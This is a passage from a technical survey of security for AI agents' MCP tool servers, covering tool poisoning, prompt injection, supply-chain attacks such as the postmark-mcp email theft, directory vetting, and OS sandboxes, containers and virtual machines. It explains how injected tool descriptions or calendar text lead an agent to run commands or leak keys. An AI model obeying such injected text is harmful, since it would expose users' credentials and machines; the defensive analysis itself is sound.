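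permissions in effect for the agent ⊆ permissions granted to the agent ∩ permissions declared by the tools in use

The documentation agent would be allowed to read the project, write the README and fetch from one documentation site. The fetch tool might declare that it needs only web access. While the agent is using only that tool, it should be able to fetch from the documentation site and do nothing else.

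But this bound applies only to the agent, which the framework defines as an instance of the language model. The fetch server's process is separate, and the formula doesn't include its rights. The events in a trace are MCP operations, such as listing tools or calling one, and don't include opening a file. A session in which the fetch server steals the key therefore has the same trace as one in which it doesn't, and a monitor that reads the trace will accept both. Extending the property to the server would require OS-level enforcement to hold the server's process to the permissions that its tools declare.

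The formula also combines the declared permissions of all the tools in use. Acharya and Gupta say that it defends against attacks that chain harmless tools together, such as reading a file with one tool and emailing it with another. But if the agent has permission for both and is using both, each step falls within the bound. A separate part of their design, a table that specifies which tools may follow which, would stop the chain.

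Their remaining property, context isolation, would prevent information from one server from influencing calls to another without authorisation. This would rule out the puppet attack, but it would also stop the documentation agent from using a fetched page in the README until somebody authorised that flow. Once authorised, the same flow could carry injected instructions. Acharya and Gupta estimate that the full design covers 91% of known attack types, but they describe the estimate as theoretical and have not implemented any of the design.

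### The confused deputy

An agent with several tools has authority from several sources, a hazard known long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators let it write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

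The operating system checked this write and allowed it because the compiler had permission to write in the directory. The compiler contained no hostile code. It was acting for both the user and the company, and it had no way to indicate whose authority it was using for a given file.

Hardy considered having the compiler reject suspicious file names, much as permission patterns do in today's agents. But users sometimes had good reasons to write to another directory, and nobody could list every sensitive file in advance. The rules for opening a file kept growing, and the last version he wrote down had fourteen "ands" and "ors".

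In tool poisoning, the model is the confused deputy. It can use every connected tool, and its tool calls don't reliably show whose instructions it is following. Middleware could in principle catch the misuse if it had the origin of each request, but it would have to get that information from the model, which the attacker has confused.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a resource and carries the permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but couldn't give it one for the billing file without already having one. Policies written for a single task, like Progent's, achieve part of this by limiting what instructions from any source can do, though they don't identify the source.

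Other components can be deputies too, including the host itself. During login to a remote server, the host may follow web addresses that the server supplies. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a malicious server can supply addresses inside the user's private network, which the host can reach but the server cannot. Permission rules for tools don't apply because no tool call takes place. The host's developers can prevent the attack by checking each address, including any redirect, or by sending these requests through a proxy that blocks internal destinations.

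An honest tool server can be misled in the same way. *Why MCP security is different* notes that the protocol doesn't inherently tell a server which user a request comes from, so a server with broad access may give everyone the same access. *Security Best Practices* describes a related fault in servers that connect many clients to another company's service under a single identity. Once a user has approved that identity, the service may skip the consent screen when an attacker's client requests access. The server can prevent this by keeping its own record of which clients each user has approved.

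### When the server is somewhere else

A remote server's code has no rights on the developer's laptop, so the server can get the SSH key only if the host, or another program there, sends it. Bugs are an exception. Beretta and colleagues cite a 2025 flaw in mcp-remote, a program that links local hosts to remote servers, which let a malicious server run code on the user's machine. Without such a bug, the server can get data from the laptop only through the host's messages, and middleware can check all of them, unlike a local server's system calls.

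The bound effects(server) ⊆ rights(process) still applies to a remote server, but the process's rights are those it has on its operator's machine, plus any the user has handed over. If the developer gives the server an access token for a code-hosting account, the server can use the token at any time, even without receiving a call. The account's provider enforces the limits on that use, not the laptop's kernel or the host, so the developer's best protection is to issue a token that permits very little.

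The host can still pin a remote server's tool definitions by comparing the ones it receives with the approved ones, but it can't pin the server's code because it has no package to hash. The operator can replace that code at any time without the user installing an update.

A remote server's descriptions and results can also influence how the model uses local tools. The Model Context Protocol post on annotations mentions a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a local tool that executes code. The attacker controlled only the text of the calendar entry, but through the local tool that text could cause code to run on the user's machine. The post concludes that the risk depends on the combination of tools in a session and can't be judged from any single server. If the documentation agent has a shell tool, a server with no access to the laptop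 may still be able to get a command run there, with the developer's rights, by leading the model to request it.

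## How often are tool servers malicious, compromised or unsafe?

A malicious server's advantages matter more in practice if many such servers exist. A tool server can be dangerous because its author designed it to do harm, because an attacker took over an honest project, or because an honest author left a flaw that others can exploit. Surveys have mostly counted flaws and careless practices, and deliberate malice is known mainly from individual cases.

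### A server that copied every email

The best-documented case is postmark-mcp, a package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. It let an agent send email through Postmark, an email delivery company. The security company Koi found that version 1.0.16 contained one extra line, which sent a blind copy of every message to the developer's server. Most of the code came from Postmark's official tool server, and the package used the same name. Postmark says it had no involvement and had not published its server on npm.

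The extra line ran inside the server, so the host could not see that there was a second recipient. According to Koi, the line was the only change in that version, so pinning the tool's definition would not have helped, but pinning the code to an earlier version would have.

The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released the malicious version on 17 September, so the 15 clean versions lasted about two days. Koi describes a tool that developers had come to rely on, but two days left very little time for that. Koi speculates that an honest developer might have turned bad, but the dates make it more likely that he planned the theft from the start.

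Koi published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, so the public learned of the theft after eight days. The developer deleted the package from npm, but this did not remove copies people had already installed.

It is unclear how many people used it. Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week and guesses that a fifth were in active use, which would mean about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643 downloads. The two figures are compatible because the package was online for less than two weeks, but neither is a count of victims, because one user can download a package many times and automated systems download packages too.

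The clearest recent case of deliberate malice involves a code editor extension rather than a tool server, though both are third-party code on a developer's machine. Arghire (2026), in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, reports that an attacker published a malicious extension in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor. The extension collected information about the user's computer and tried to open a channel for remote access.

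### Honest servers that attackers take over

An attacker who takes over an established project doesn't need to attract users. An attacker can also hijack one of the many packages a server depends on, and the server's author may not notice.

Pinning a server's version does not necessarily prevent this. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes a server in the lab of Corelight, a network security company. The server was pinned to one release, but over five weeks it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, and 23 of its 69 packages changed version. The program that launched the server ignored the project's lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of each dependency. Whenever it rebuilt the server's environment, it selected the dependencies again from PyPI, the public registry for Python packages.

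Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from its laboratory and two vendors' catalogues. For 23 of them, the recommended installation could fetch new dependencies in this way. The sample is small and not random, and it shows only how many servers were exposed to this kind of attack. All the new packages may have been legitimate updates.

Corelight also tested a fix, which was to install five servers once from their lock files and launch the installed copies directly. None of their packages changed over two weeks and 457 launches. But freezing a server also keeps out security patches. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day.

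Zorz reports one actual attack of this kind. In June 2026, a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm, a self-spreading malicious program, hit "MCP-themed" packages on PyPI and tried to steal keys for AI coding assistants. "MCP-themed" could describe libraries as well as tool servers, and Zorz doesn't say how many victims there were.

A takeover of agent software in February 2026 is better documented. According to The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026), someone used a compromised publishing token to release an altered version of Cline CLI, a coding assistant, that installed a separate AI agent called OpenClaw without the user's permission. The attack did little damage because OpenClaw is not malicious and did not start running. But people downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times in the eight hours it was available. A launcher that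 regularly rebuilds a server's environment could easily fetch a hijacked dependency in that time.

An attacker may be able to take over a remote server by buying its expired domain. *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article by the security company OX Security in The Hacker News, describes 15,465 servers listed in five registries, which shared 5,095 distinct hostnames. About 2.3% of the hostnames no longer led anywhere. Six belonged to expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year, and a new owner would receive requests from every agent still set up to use the old server. OX does not report that anyone has done this. It also found that 15.6% of the hostnames were on infrastructure outside the United States, which matters for data regulation but is little help in judging whether a server is malicious.

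### Honest servers with flaws

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how common security flaws were in 1,899 open-source servers, 343 from the official MCP collection and 1,556 from elsewhere on GitHub. They ran SonarQube, a conventional tool that searches source code for dangerous patterns. It found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of the servers. The most common was an exposed credential, found in 3.6% of servers.

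The 7.2% counts servers in which SonarQube flagged a vulnerability, so it doesn't estimate how many are malicious. An honest server can be counted because its author carelessly left a password in it. A malicious server can also have no vulnerabilities for SonarQube to find. The extra line in postmark-mcp, for example, added a blind copy, which is an ordinary feature of email rather than a programming mistake. Even as a count of vulnerable servers, the figure is imprecise, because attackers may not be able to exploit every pattern SonarQube flags, and it misses flaws that match none of its patterns.

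The rate depends heavily on what the analyser counts as a problem. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) applied three analysers to 222 Python servers and found at least one weakness in 86% of them. The twelvefold gap between studies probably has more to do with the analysers than with the samples, because a "weakness" can be much less serious than a usable vulnerability.

Testing live servers avoids some of these problems. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 servers that were reachable over the internet and found that 91.8% did not use OAuth, a standard way to grant a program limited access to an account. Some of the servers without OAuth may have used another form of authentication, and a server that only offers public information may need none. More worryingly, the study found 687 instances of tools that could run shell commands without access controls. But many of the servers were probably short-lived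 experiments, since 41.6% disappeared between measurements about three days apart.

Lists of confirmed vulnerabilities show how serious the flaws can be. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) validated 24, 14 of them rated critical. Researchers are more likely to look for and report severe flaws, so these lists can't show how common such flaws are among all servers.

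Some flawed servers remain popular after their developers have abandoned them. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that researchers at Glow Labs found four high-severity flaws in archived reference servers from Anthropic. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker could use prompt injection to make this server run any command on the user's machine, even though the user had approved only web browsing. A flawed server can therefore be as dangerous as a malicious one, and the host's permission for the browser tool does not prevent the attack.

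The maintainers told Glow that no fix would come from the archived repository. Zorz reports no known exploitation, but the deprecated packages Glow counted have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025, from both people and automated systems. Some of these downloads come from coding agents. In 98% of the sessions Glow studied, the agent appeared to have taken the old package's name from the model's training data. Glow examined only sessions in which an agent had suggested or installed a deprecated server, so the 98% doesn't measure how often agents do this.

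A server's credentials affect how much damage a flaw or takeover can do. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) describes a study by Astrix, which sells credential security. Astrix collected the README files of 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model classify them. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server. Astrix concluded that 88% of servers need credentials, 53% use long-lived keys or tokens, and only 8.5% use OAuth. A thief can use a long-lived key until somebody revokes it, even long after the user has removed the server.

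Astrix examined what developers wrote about their servers, not the code. Skverer acknowledges that the language model probably misjudged whether some servers need credentials, and it could not identify the type of credential for 26.4% of them. The study also didn't count stolen keys.

All these percentages count each server equally, however many people use it. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 8,401 projects from six directories and classified more than half as low-value or abandoned. A flaw in one of those may affect nobody, but it counts as much as a flaw in a server with thousands of users. A typical user's risk could therefore be well above or below the rate for listed servers.

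### How many descriptions are poisoned?

Hasan and colleagues also ran mcp-scan, a scanner designed for MCP servers, and report tool poisoning in 5.5% of servers. This looks much more like the share of servers that are malicious, because an honest author has little reason to hide instructions in a tool's description. But the scan results are based on the text alone and don't show why somebody wrote it.

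The security blog northecho scanned 1,139 servers and found no confirmed cases of tool poisoning. The suspicious passages included material for testing a defence against poisoning, an application's instructions to protect its own model, and a harmless request to "pass chat history". The blog is a small independent source and its result depends on one reviewer's judgement, but it suggests that some of the 5.5% could be false alarms.

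The scanner can also miss attacks. In *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), mcp-scan detected only 4 of 120 servers that the researchers had built to be malicious. The true poisoning rate could therefore be lower than 5.5% because of false alarms or higher because of missed attacks. Hasan and colleagues warn that MCP-specific vulnerabilities are hard to detect with existing tools.

### What directories and users notice

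Most people find servers through online directories, so a directory that vetted its listings could keep many malicious servers away from users. In *Beyond the Protocol*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested three popular directories, Smithery.ai, MCP.so and Glama. They submitted a weather server whose code called a disguised function with a slightly misspelt name. The function was harmless, but they wrote in the README that the server simulated malicious behaviour. All three directories accepted the server, and Glama labelled it "safe to use".

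This is good evidence that nobody at the directories had read the README carefully. It is weaker evidence about their code scanners, because the code contained no harmful operation for a scanner to find. The directories also link to a project's GitHub page instead of hosting the code, so an author could change the code after a review.

OX Security later ran a larger test with a harmless demonstration server, and 9 of 11 directories accepted it, according to Хакер's *В MCP нашли критическую уязвимость, но в Anthropic называю ее «ожидаемым поведением»* (2026). Both tests show that a malicious author could probably get listed, but not how many have.

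Song and colleagues also tested whether users would notice malicious servers. They built an imitation directory of 13 servers, four of them malicious, and asked 20 people to choose servers for a travel-planning agent. Participants chose about three each, and 15 of the 20 (75%) chose at least one malicious server. Someone picking three of the 13 at random would include a malicious one about 71% of the time, so participants did about as well as chance at avoiding them.

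The researchers then told the participants that four servers were malicious and asked them which ones. One person, a developer with security experience, found all four, and eight found none. Most participants had some familiarity with MCP, so ordinary users might do worse. At least 14 participants said that star ratings, verified icons and similar assurances increased their trust, so an undeserved "safe" label is worse than no label.

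### The dispute over starting local servers

In April 2026, OX Security claimed that the official MCP software had a systemic flaw in the way it starts local servers. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* describes how OX came to this view. GPT Researcher, an AI research agent, let users add a local tool server by entering the command that starts it. OX found that the agent would run any command, even one that didn't start a tool server. In that case, the user received an error message, but only after the command had run.

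OX traced this behaviour to Anthropic's original MCP code, which many other projects use. It found ten vulnerabilities in those projects and estimated that as many as 200,000 servers were at risk. This estimate reflects how widely people use the software, not how many servers attackers have broken into.

Anthropic called the behaviour expected and told OX that it was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change", meaning the change to the agent's configuration. According to Хакер, Anthropic updated its security policy a week after OX first contacted it, to advise caution with stdio adapters. OX replied that the warning fixed nothing.

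Both sides agree on what the software does but disagree about whether the user's consent counts as a security boundary. Anthropic holds that a user who approves a configuration has authorised the command in it. ARMO, another security company, takes a similar position. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* reports ARMO's argument that starting a local server is no more dangerous than installing a software package, but rejects its conclusion. OX argues that tens of thousands of developers build on the official code and can't all be expected to add the missing checks, so the code itself should refuse dangerous commands.

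Anthropic's argument works best when the person who gives permission owns the machine, as when a developer adds a server to their own laptop. But if a company runs an agent as a web service and lets visitors configure tool servers, a visitor can consent to a command that runs on the company's machine, and that consent doesn't protect the company. Anthropic would hold the service's developer responsible for preventing this, while OX would have the official software prevent it for everyone.

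A host may also fail to ask for consent. OX reported that prompt injection could change the MCP configuration in Windsurf, a coding tool, without any action by the user. That is a flaw in the host by Anthropic's standard. When a host does ask, people often approve without reading the request.

flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists four changes that OX proposed. The software would run only commands declared in a manifest, block high-risk programs by default, and require users to switch on a "dangerous mode" for configurations with variable arguments. Directories would require each server to have a security manifest signed by a developer with a verified identity.

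These changes would make it harder to pass off an arbitrary command as a tool server. But a list of permitted programs is a weak defence by itself, since OX got around such lists in two projects by misusing a permitted program's arguments. The changes also wouldn't control a malicious server once it was running. Verified identities might have exposed postmark-mcp as an impostor, but they don't guarantee honesty. Koi says postmark-mcp's developer published under his real name and had a record of legitimate projects.

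OX has since put more emphasis on vetting. In its October article in The Hacker News, it says the protocol "isn't the problem" and blames people's trust in unvetted servers, though it still describes the April findings as critical vulnerabilities. The two sides agree more on what users should do than on who is at fault. OX recommends running MCP services in a sandbox, and the protocol's own guidance recommends the same for local servers.

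## What do OS sandboxes, containers and virtual machines enforce?

A sandbox limits a malicious local server by shrinking rights(process), the set of things that the operating system lets the server's process do.

### A refused request

Suppose the developer starts the fetch server in a sandbox that lets it read its own program files and the system's shared libraries, but nothing in the developer's home directory. The server still contains the code that steals the SSH key. When that code runs on a Linux machine, the request goes through these steps:

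1. The server's process makes the system call for opening a file and passes the key's path to the kernel.
2. The kernel looks up its own record of the process, which holds the process's account and sandbox rules. The record is in the kernel's memory, where the server can't edit it.
3. The kernel follows the path to the actual file. A link to the key, or an unusual way of writing its path, leads to the same file and so to the same check.
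4. The kernel finds that the developer's account owns the file, so the ordinary permission check passes. But no sandbox rule allows the read, so the kernel returns an error.

If the kernel had allowed the request, it would have returned a handle, a number that the process uses to refer to the open file. Without a handle, the server can't read any of the key.

The kernel's decision depends on three inputs:

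decision = f(rules of the process, file, operation)

The kernel doesn't consider the tool call, the model's reasoning or the server's description of itself when it decides whether to allow an operation. A server that attempts a forbidden operation gets the same error at start-up, during an approved fetch and between calls, even if injected text has completely fooled the model. But the kernel also refuses a legitimate read that the developer forgot to allow, whatever explanation the server gives.

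The kernel makes this check when a process opens a file, and later reads through the handle rely on that decision. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of reusing earlier checks in this way. For example, if the host had the key open when it launched the server and let the server inherit the handle, the server could read the key even if its rules blocked the path.

### Why child processes stay inside

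Hostile code can't get around the sandbox by starting a second program, such as a shell, to open the key. On Linux, a new process starts as a copy of its parent, including the sandbox rules, and loading a different program into it does not remove them.

Inheritance has an especially clear form in Landlock, a part of the Linux kernel for building sandboxes. According to Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, a process can add a layer of rules to itself but can never remove one, and each child starts with all of its parent's layers. An access must pass the ordinary permission check and every layer, so:

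rights(process) ⊆ rights(account) ∩ L₁ ∩ L₂ ∩ … ∩ Lₙ

Here Lᵢ is what layer i allows, and n is at most 16. Suppose the host starts a server with a layer that allows only the project folder, and the server then adds a layer that allows the project's docs folder and the whole home directory. The server can then access only the docs folder, so even hostile code can only tighten its own sandbox.

Landlock also restricts two indirect ways for a process to gain rights. The first is to start a program that runs with its owner's rights, often the administrator's, no matter who starts it. An ordinary process must permanently give up the ability to gain rights this way before it can apply Landlock rules to itself. The second is to take control of another process through the system calls that debuggers use. The kernel allows this only if the target is in the same sandbox or one nested inside it. Without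 this restriction, the fetch server could make the developer's unsandboxed editor open the key.

### Seatbelt on macOS

Seatbelt is the sandbox mechanism built into macOS. The program that launches a process supplies a policy as text, and the kernel enforces it on that process and its children. Vaughan, in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, shows a simplified policy from OpenAI's coding agent. In the same notation, a policy for the documentation agent's filesystem server could begin like this:

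```
(deny default)
(allow file-read*  (subpath "/project"))
(allow file-write* (literal "/project/README.md"))
```

The first line blocks everything that no other line allows. The server can read anything in the project folder but write only to the README. A working policy would need more lines, since every program reads some system files when it starts. It might also need to allow writes to the folder that contains the README, because many programs save a file by writing a temporary copy and renaming it.

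Seatbelt evaluates each path at the moment of access, after following links, so its rules also apply to files created after the process started. Its network rules are much cruder. Vaughan reports that Seatbelt can't filter by domain name, so on its own it can't confine the fetch server to one documentation site.

### Namespaces, Landlock and seccomp on Linux

Sandbox tools on Linux combine several mechanisms, each of which enforces some of the restrictions. For example, OpenAI's Codex CLI used Landlock with seccomp on Linux when Willison (2025) summarised its design in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*.

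A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of some system resource. The tool bubblewrap uses namespaces to build a sandbox. According to its documentation, it starts with an empty file tree and adds only the directories that its caller lists, which can be read-only. The SSH key is then missing from the fetch server's view, so the kernel reports that no such file exists. Other namespaces can hide the machine's processes and its network. A process in a new network namespace has only a loopback device, through which programs inside the namespace can communicate with each other.

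Landlock restricts what a process can do in the file tree without changing the tree. Each rule names a file or folder and the actions permitted there, and a process can apply rules to itself without administrator rights. Salaün argues that namespaces were not designed for access control and lack fine-grained rules, and that their complexity can cause security problems when untrusted processes can manipulate them.

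Landlock can't express every restriction either. Within one layer, an action is allowed if any rule along the path allows it, so a rule that allows access to the project folder also allows access to the .env file inside it, and no other rule in that layer can exclude the file. A mount namespace can hide the file by mounting an empty one over it. Landlock's network rules can restrict ports but not hosts. Nearly all websites use the same port, so a rule that lets the fetch server reach the documentation site also lets it reach an attacker's site.

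Landlock's coverage also depends on the kernel version. Early versions couldn't stop a process from emptying a file it was not allowed to write, and rules for TCP and UDP, the two main ways of sending network traffic, arrived in different versions. Salaün's tutorial recommends a best-effort approach, in which a program uses whatever protections the running kernel has and continues without Landlock if there are none. That is sensible for a trusted program that needs some protection against its own bugs, but it is better not to start a server that may be hostile if the required protections are missing. The agent sandbox that Wang and Zheng built in *Sandlock* (2026) won't run on a kernel that lacks the Landlock features it needs.

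Seccomp filters system calls. A process installs a filter, a small program that the kernel runs on each call, and the filter can allow the call, return an error or kill the process. The filter receives the call's number and arguments. When a process opens a file, the path argument is only a memory address, and the filter can't read the path stored there. Seccomp can therefore stop the fetch server from opening any files, but it can't distinguish the README from the SSH key.

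This restriction is deliberate, because if a filter read the path from the process's memory, another thread in that process could change the path after the check and before the kernel used it. System call filtering is meant to reduce the amount of kernel code that a process can reach, but the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that it "isn't a sandbox".

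Wang and Zheng's Sandlock combines Landlock and seccomp with a supervisor, a separate trusted process. Landlock and seccomp enforce every rule that can be fixed in advance, such as which folders are readable. When a decision depends on facts known only at run time, seccomp pauses the system call and notifies the supervisor. For example, when the fetch server tries to connect to an address, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself, so the server can't swap the address after the check.

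The supervisor can also tighten the rules while a program runs. Installing a package requires the network, but running its tests usually doesn't, so the supervisor can remove network access when it detects the command that starts the tests. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on the command's name to enforce the limits, because hostile code can rename a program or write its own version. The name only triggers a change in the limits, which the kernel then enforces.

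### Egress control

Neither Seatbelt nor Landlock can restrict a process to named websites, so sandboxes usually use a proxy for this. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) says that a sandboxed process in Claude Code can reach the internet only through a local socket, a channel between programs on the same machine, which connects to a proxy outside the sandbox. When the process requests a website, the proxy checks the domain against an approved list and makes the connection, refuses it or asks the user.

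The proxy is an ordinary program, like the MCP gateways that check tool calls, but it is harder to bypass because the kernel blocks every other network connection. If the fetch server ignores the proxy and tries to connect directly, the connection fails. Without the kernel's block, a tool server could ignore the host's proxy settings and connect anyway.

According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the built-in proxy decides whether to allow a connection based on the domain name that the program supplies, and does not decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that code inside the sandbox might therefore reach an unlisted site through a listed one, and that listing a broad entry, such as a whole code-hosting site, creates a way to send out stolen data.

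An organisation can instead use a proxy that decrypts the traffic. It must then install its own certificate inside the sandbox so that programs there accept the proxy in place of the real website. Sandlock offers this as an option and can then apply rules based on the type of request and the page, for example to allow downloads from the documentation site but no uploads. However, the proxy can read everything that passes through it, including passwords, so the user has to trust it too.

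A sandbox also needs to control how domain names are looked up and translated into addresses. Sandlock looks up each approved name once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps the result so that nobody can later redirect the name to another machine. NVIDIA recommends limiting lookups to trusted servers, because the lookups themselves can carry data out.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

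Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs to limit both file and network access. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out any file it can read, such as an SSH key. Without file limits, it could change files that other programs rely on and get network access through those programs.

A server can get around limits on its network access if the sandbox doesn't also limit where it can write files. Suppose the fetch server can contact only the documentation site but can write anywhere in the developer's home directory. It could alter the script that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal. That script runs outside the sandbox with the developer's full rights, so commands added to it could do things the sandbox blocks, such as contacting other sites.

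Many sandboxes limit reading much less than writing. According to Anthropic's documentation from May 2026, sandboxed commands can read the whole computer by default, except for certain directories. Vaughan's simplified policy for Codex also allows all reads. This is reasonable because development tools read libraries and settings from many places, and a strict list of allowed locations breaks them. But unless the user blocks reads from the folder that holds the SSH key, only the network limit protects the key. NVIDIA makes network and write limits mandatory but only recommends limits on reading outside the project.

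Limits on file access also don't protect secrets that a process already has in memory. A new process normally receives a copy of its parent's environment variables, which often include access keys for online services. NVIDIA recommends starting the sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those the task needs.

### What a container adds and what it shares

A container applies the same Linux mechanisms to a whole working environment. It has its own network, process list and file tree, which is usually built from an image containing an operating system's standard files and the required programs. A fetch server in a container can't read the developer's SSH key because the image doesn't include it. The developer can still expose the key by sharing their entire home directory with the container.

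The default is therefore safer than in a typical process sandbox, which starts with the developer's files and blocks access to some of them. Containers also make it easier to confine the agent software and its tool servers together. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends a container, among other options, for unattended work because both can run inside it.

A container's processes make system calls to the same kernel as the developer's other programs, and only that kernel keeps them apart. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which proposes a design for running agents on server clusters, points out that a single kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape. The same is true of bubblewrap and Landlock. The gVisor project, which makes an alternative, describes such a process as "only one system call away from host compromise". This correctly places the risk in system calls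 to the shared kernel but overstates the danger, since the call has to hit an exploitable flaw.

Stricter settings can reduce the risk of running an agent in a container, but the container still shares the host's kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends running the container without administrator rights, making its system files read-only and removing special privileges. It also recommends a fresh container for each session, because one that persists can carry data from one user to the next.

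On a Mac, container sandboxes run inside a Linux virtual machine that a program such as Docker Desktop supplies (Prasakis, 2026, *SideKernel*). The containers share that virtual machine's kernel rather than the Mac's, so a flaw in the Linux kernel would not by itself give an attacker control of the Mac.

### gVisor's second kernel

gVisor puts another kernel between the container and the machine. Its main component, the Sentry, is an ordinary program written in Go that reimplements Linux's system calls, file handling and networking. It intercepts every call the confined process makes and handles it in its own code. If the fetch server asks for its process number, for example, the Sentry answers from its own table, and the machine's kernel never receives the request.

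Some requests, such as reading a file the developer has shared with the container, need the real machine. gVisor's *Security Model* explains that a separate process called the Gofer manages access to those files and passes handles to the Sentry. The Sentry can't create network sockets on the machine itself unless the user enables host networking, and it can open files there only in a mode called directfs. An attacker who took over the Sentry would therefore control only a tightly sandboxed process, and would still have to find a flaw in the small part of the real kernel that the process can reach.

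The Sentry has to imitate Linux closely enough for ordinary programs to work, but it doesn't implement every feature. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) reports that gVisor supports fewer programs than Docker does. gVisor is also slower for programs that make many system calls, including many build tools.

### Virtual machines

A virtual machine gives the confined programs a complete kernel of their own. When the fetch server tries to open the SSH key, this guest kernel searches the virtual disk, which doesn't contain the key. If the attacker then exploits a flaw in the guest kernel and takes full control of it, they control only the virtual machine. In a container, which shares the host's kernel, taking over the kernel would give them control of the host. To get out of a virtual machine, they would also have to defeat the hypervisor,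 the software that runs virtual machines and isolates them from the real one.

A hypervisor exposes much less to attack than a kernel does. A guest affects the real machine mainly through a few virtual devices, such as a disk and a network card, and a microVM has even fewer. Firecracker, a program for running microVMs, emulates only a handful of devices. *Tracekit Box* (2026) uses it for an agent sandbox partly because the host decides which channels the guest gets. Kata Containers runs each container, or small group of related containers, in its own lightweight virtual machine, so people can use familiar container tools with a separate kernel. A full virtual machine runs a complete operating system, with more devices and more reserved memory than a microVM.

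NVIDIA recommends virtualisation over gVisor, which it says offers different and potentially weaker guarantees. gVisor's developers reply that virtualisation hardware doesn't make a system safer by itself, since the code that emulates devices can be more complicated than a simple system call. This is a fair point about virtual machines that emulate many devices, but it applies less to Firecracker, which emulates few. gVisor's own introduction calls virtual machines the gold standard of isolation and justifies gVisor mostly by its efficiency, so the two sides don't disagree much.

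Prasakis accepts that a container isolates less well than a microVM, but thinks Seatbelt and a microVM are harder to compare because the result depends on which attacks one has in mind. A narrow Seatbelt policy might block more than a microVM if the developer has given the microVM every file and an open network.

A virtual machine needs egress control as much as a process sandbox does, because a separate kernel does not by itself limit network access. Prasakis distinguishes the boundary between the sandbox and the user's machine from the one between the sandbox and the outside world. A virtual machine enforces the first boundary well. But if it contains the project's private code and can contact any website, a hostile program inside it can upload that code without attacking the hypervisor.

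### Start-up time and overhead

The table lists these differences and approximate start-up times. The times come from Wang and Zheng, except Firecracker's, which *Tracekit Box* puts in the low hundreds of milliseconds.

| Boundary | What it shares with the developer's programs | What an attacker must defeat to escape | Start-up time | Main running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Kernel and installed programs | The kernel | 6 ms (Sandlock), 30 ms (bubblewrap) | Very small |
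| Container | Kernel | The kernel | 300 ms (Docker without administrator rights) | Small |
| gVisor | Kernel, through a narrow interface | The Sentry, then the kernel | 200 ms | Slower system calls |
| MicroVM | Hardware, through a hypervisor | The guest kernel, in most cases, then the hypervisor | 100 ms to a few hundred (Firecracker) | Memory for a second kernel |
| Full virtual machine | Hardware, through a hypervisor | The guest kernel, in most cases, then the hypervisor | Longest, since a whole operating system boots | Memory and disk for a second system |

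These times are rough. Wang works for the company that develops Sandlock, and the comparison with Docker comes from a single workstation. Surprisingly, Docker is also listed as taking longer to start than a virtual machine. The Docker figure probably includes preparing the image and network, while the Firecracker figure may cover little more than booting a minimal kernel. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface* reports the expected order, with Kata starting more slowly than Docker.

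How much start-up time matters depends on how often a sandbox starts. Wang and Zheng considered agents that run dozens of short commands a minute. At 40 commands a minute, a 300-millisecond delay per command adds 12 seconds of waiting each minute, while a 6-millisecond delay adds about a quarter of a second. But a host normally launches a local tool server once and keeps it running for the session, so an extra 300 milliseconds is hardly noticeable. Start-up time is therefore a poor reason not to put a tool server in a container or a microVM.

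Overhead after start-up depends on the workload. Wang and Zheng found that the in-memory database Redis ran as fast in Sandlock as without it, within measurement noise. *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026) tested a web server on specialised ARM hardware and measured lower throughput under Kata than under runC, a standard container runner. The set-up was too unusual for the exact figures to apply to a laptop. NVIDIA considers virtualisation overhead modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its language model, which seems right for most tool servers.

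### The reference-monitor requirements

Anderson required a reference monitor to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse completely. OS sandboxes, containers and virtual machines don't fully meet all three requirements, and each falls short in a different way.

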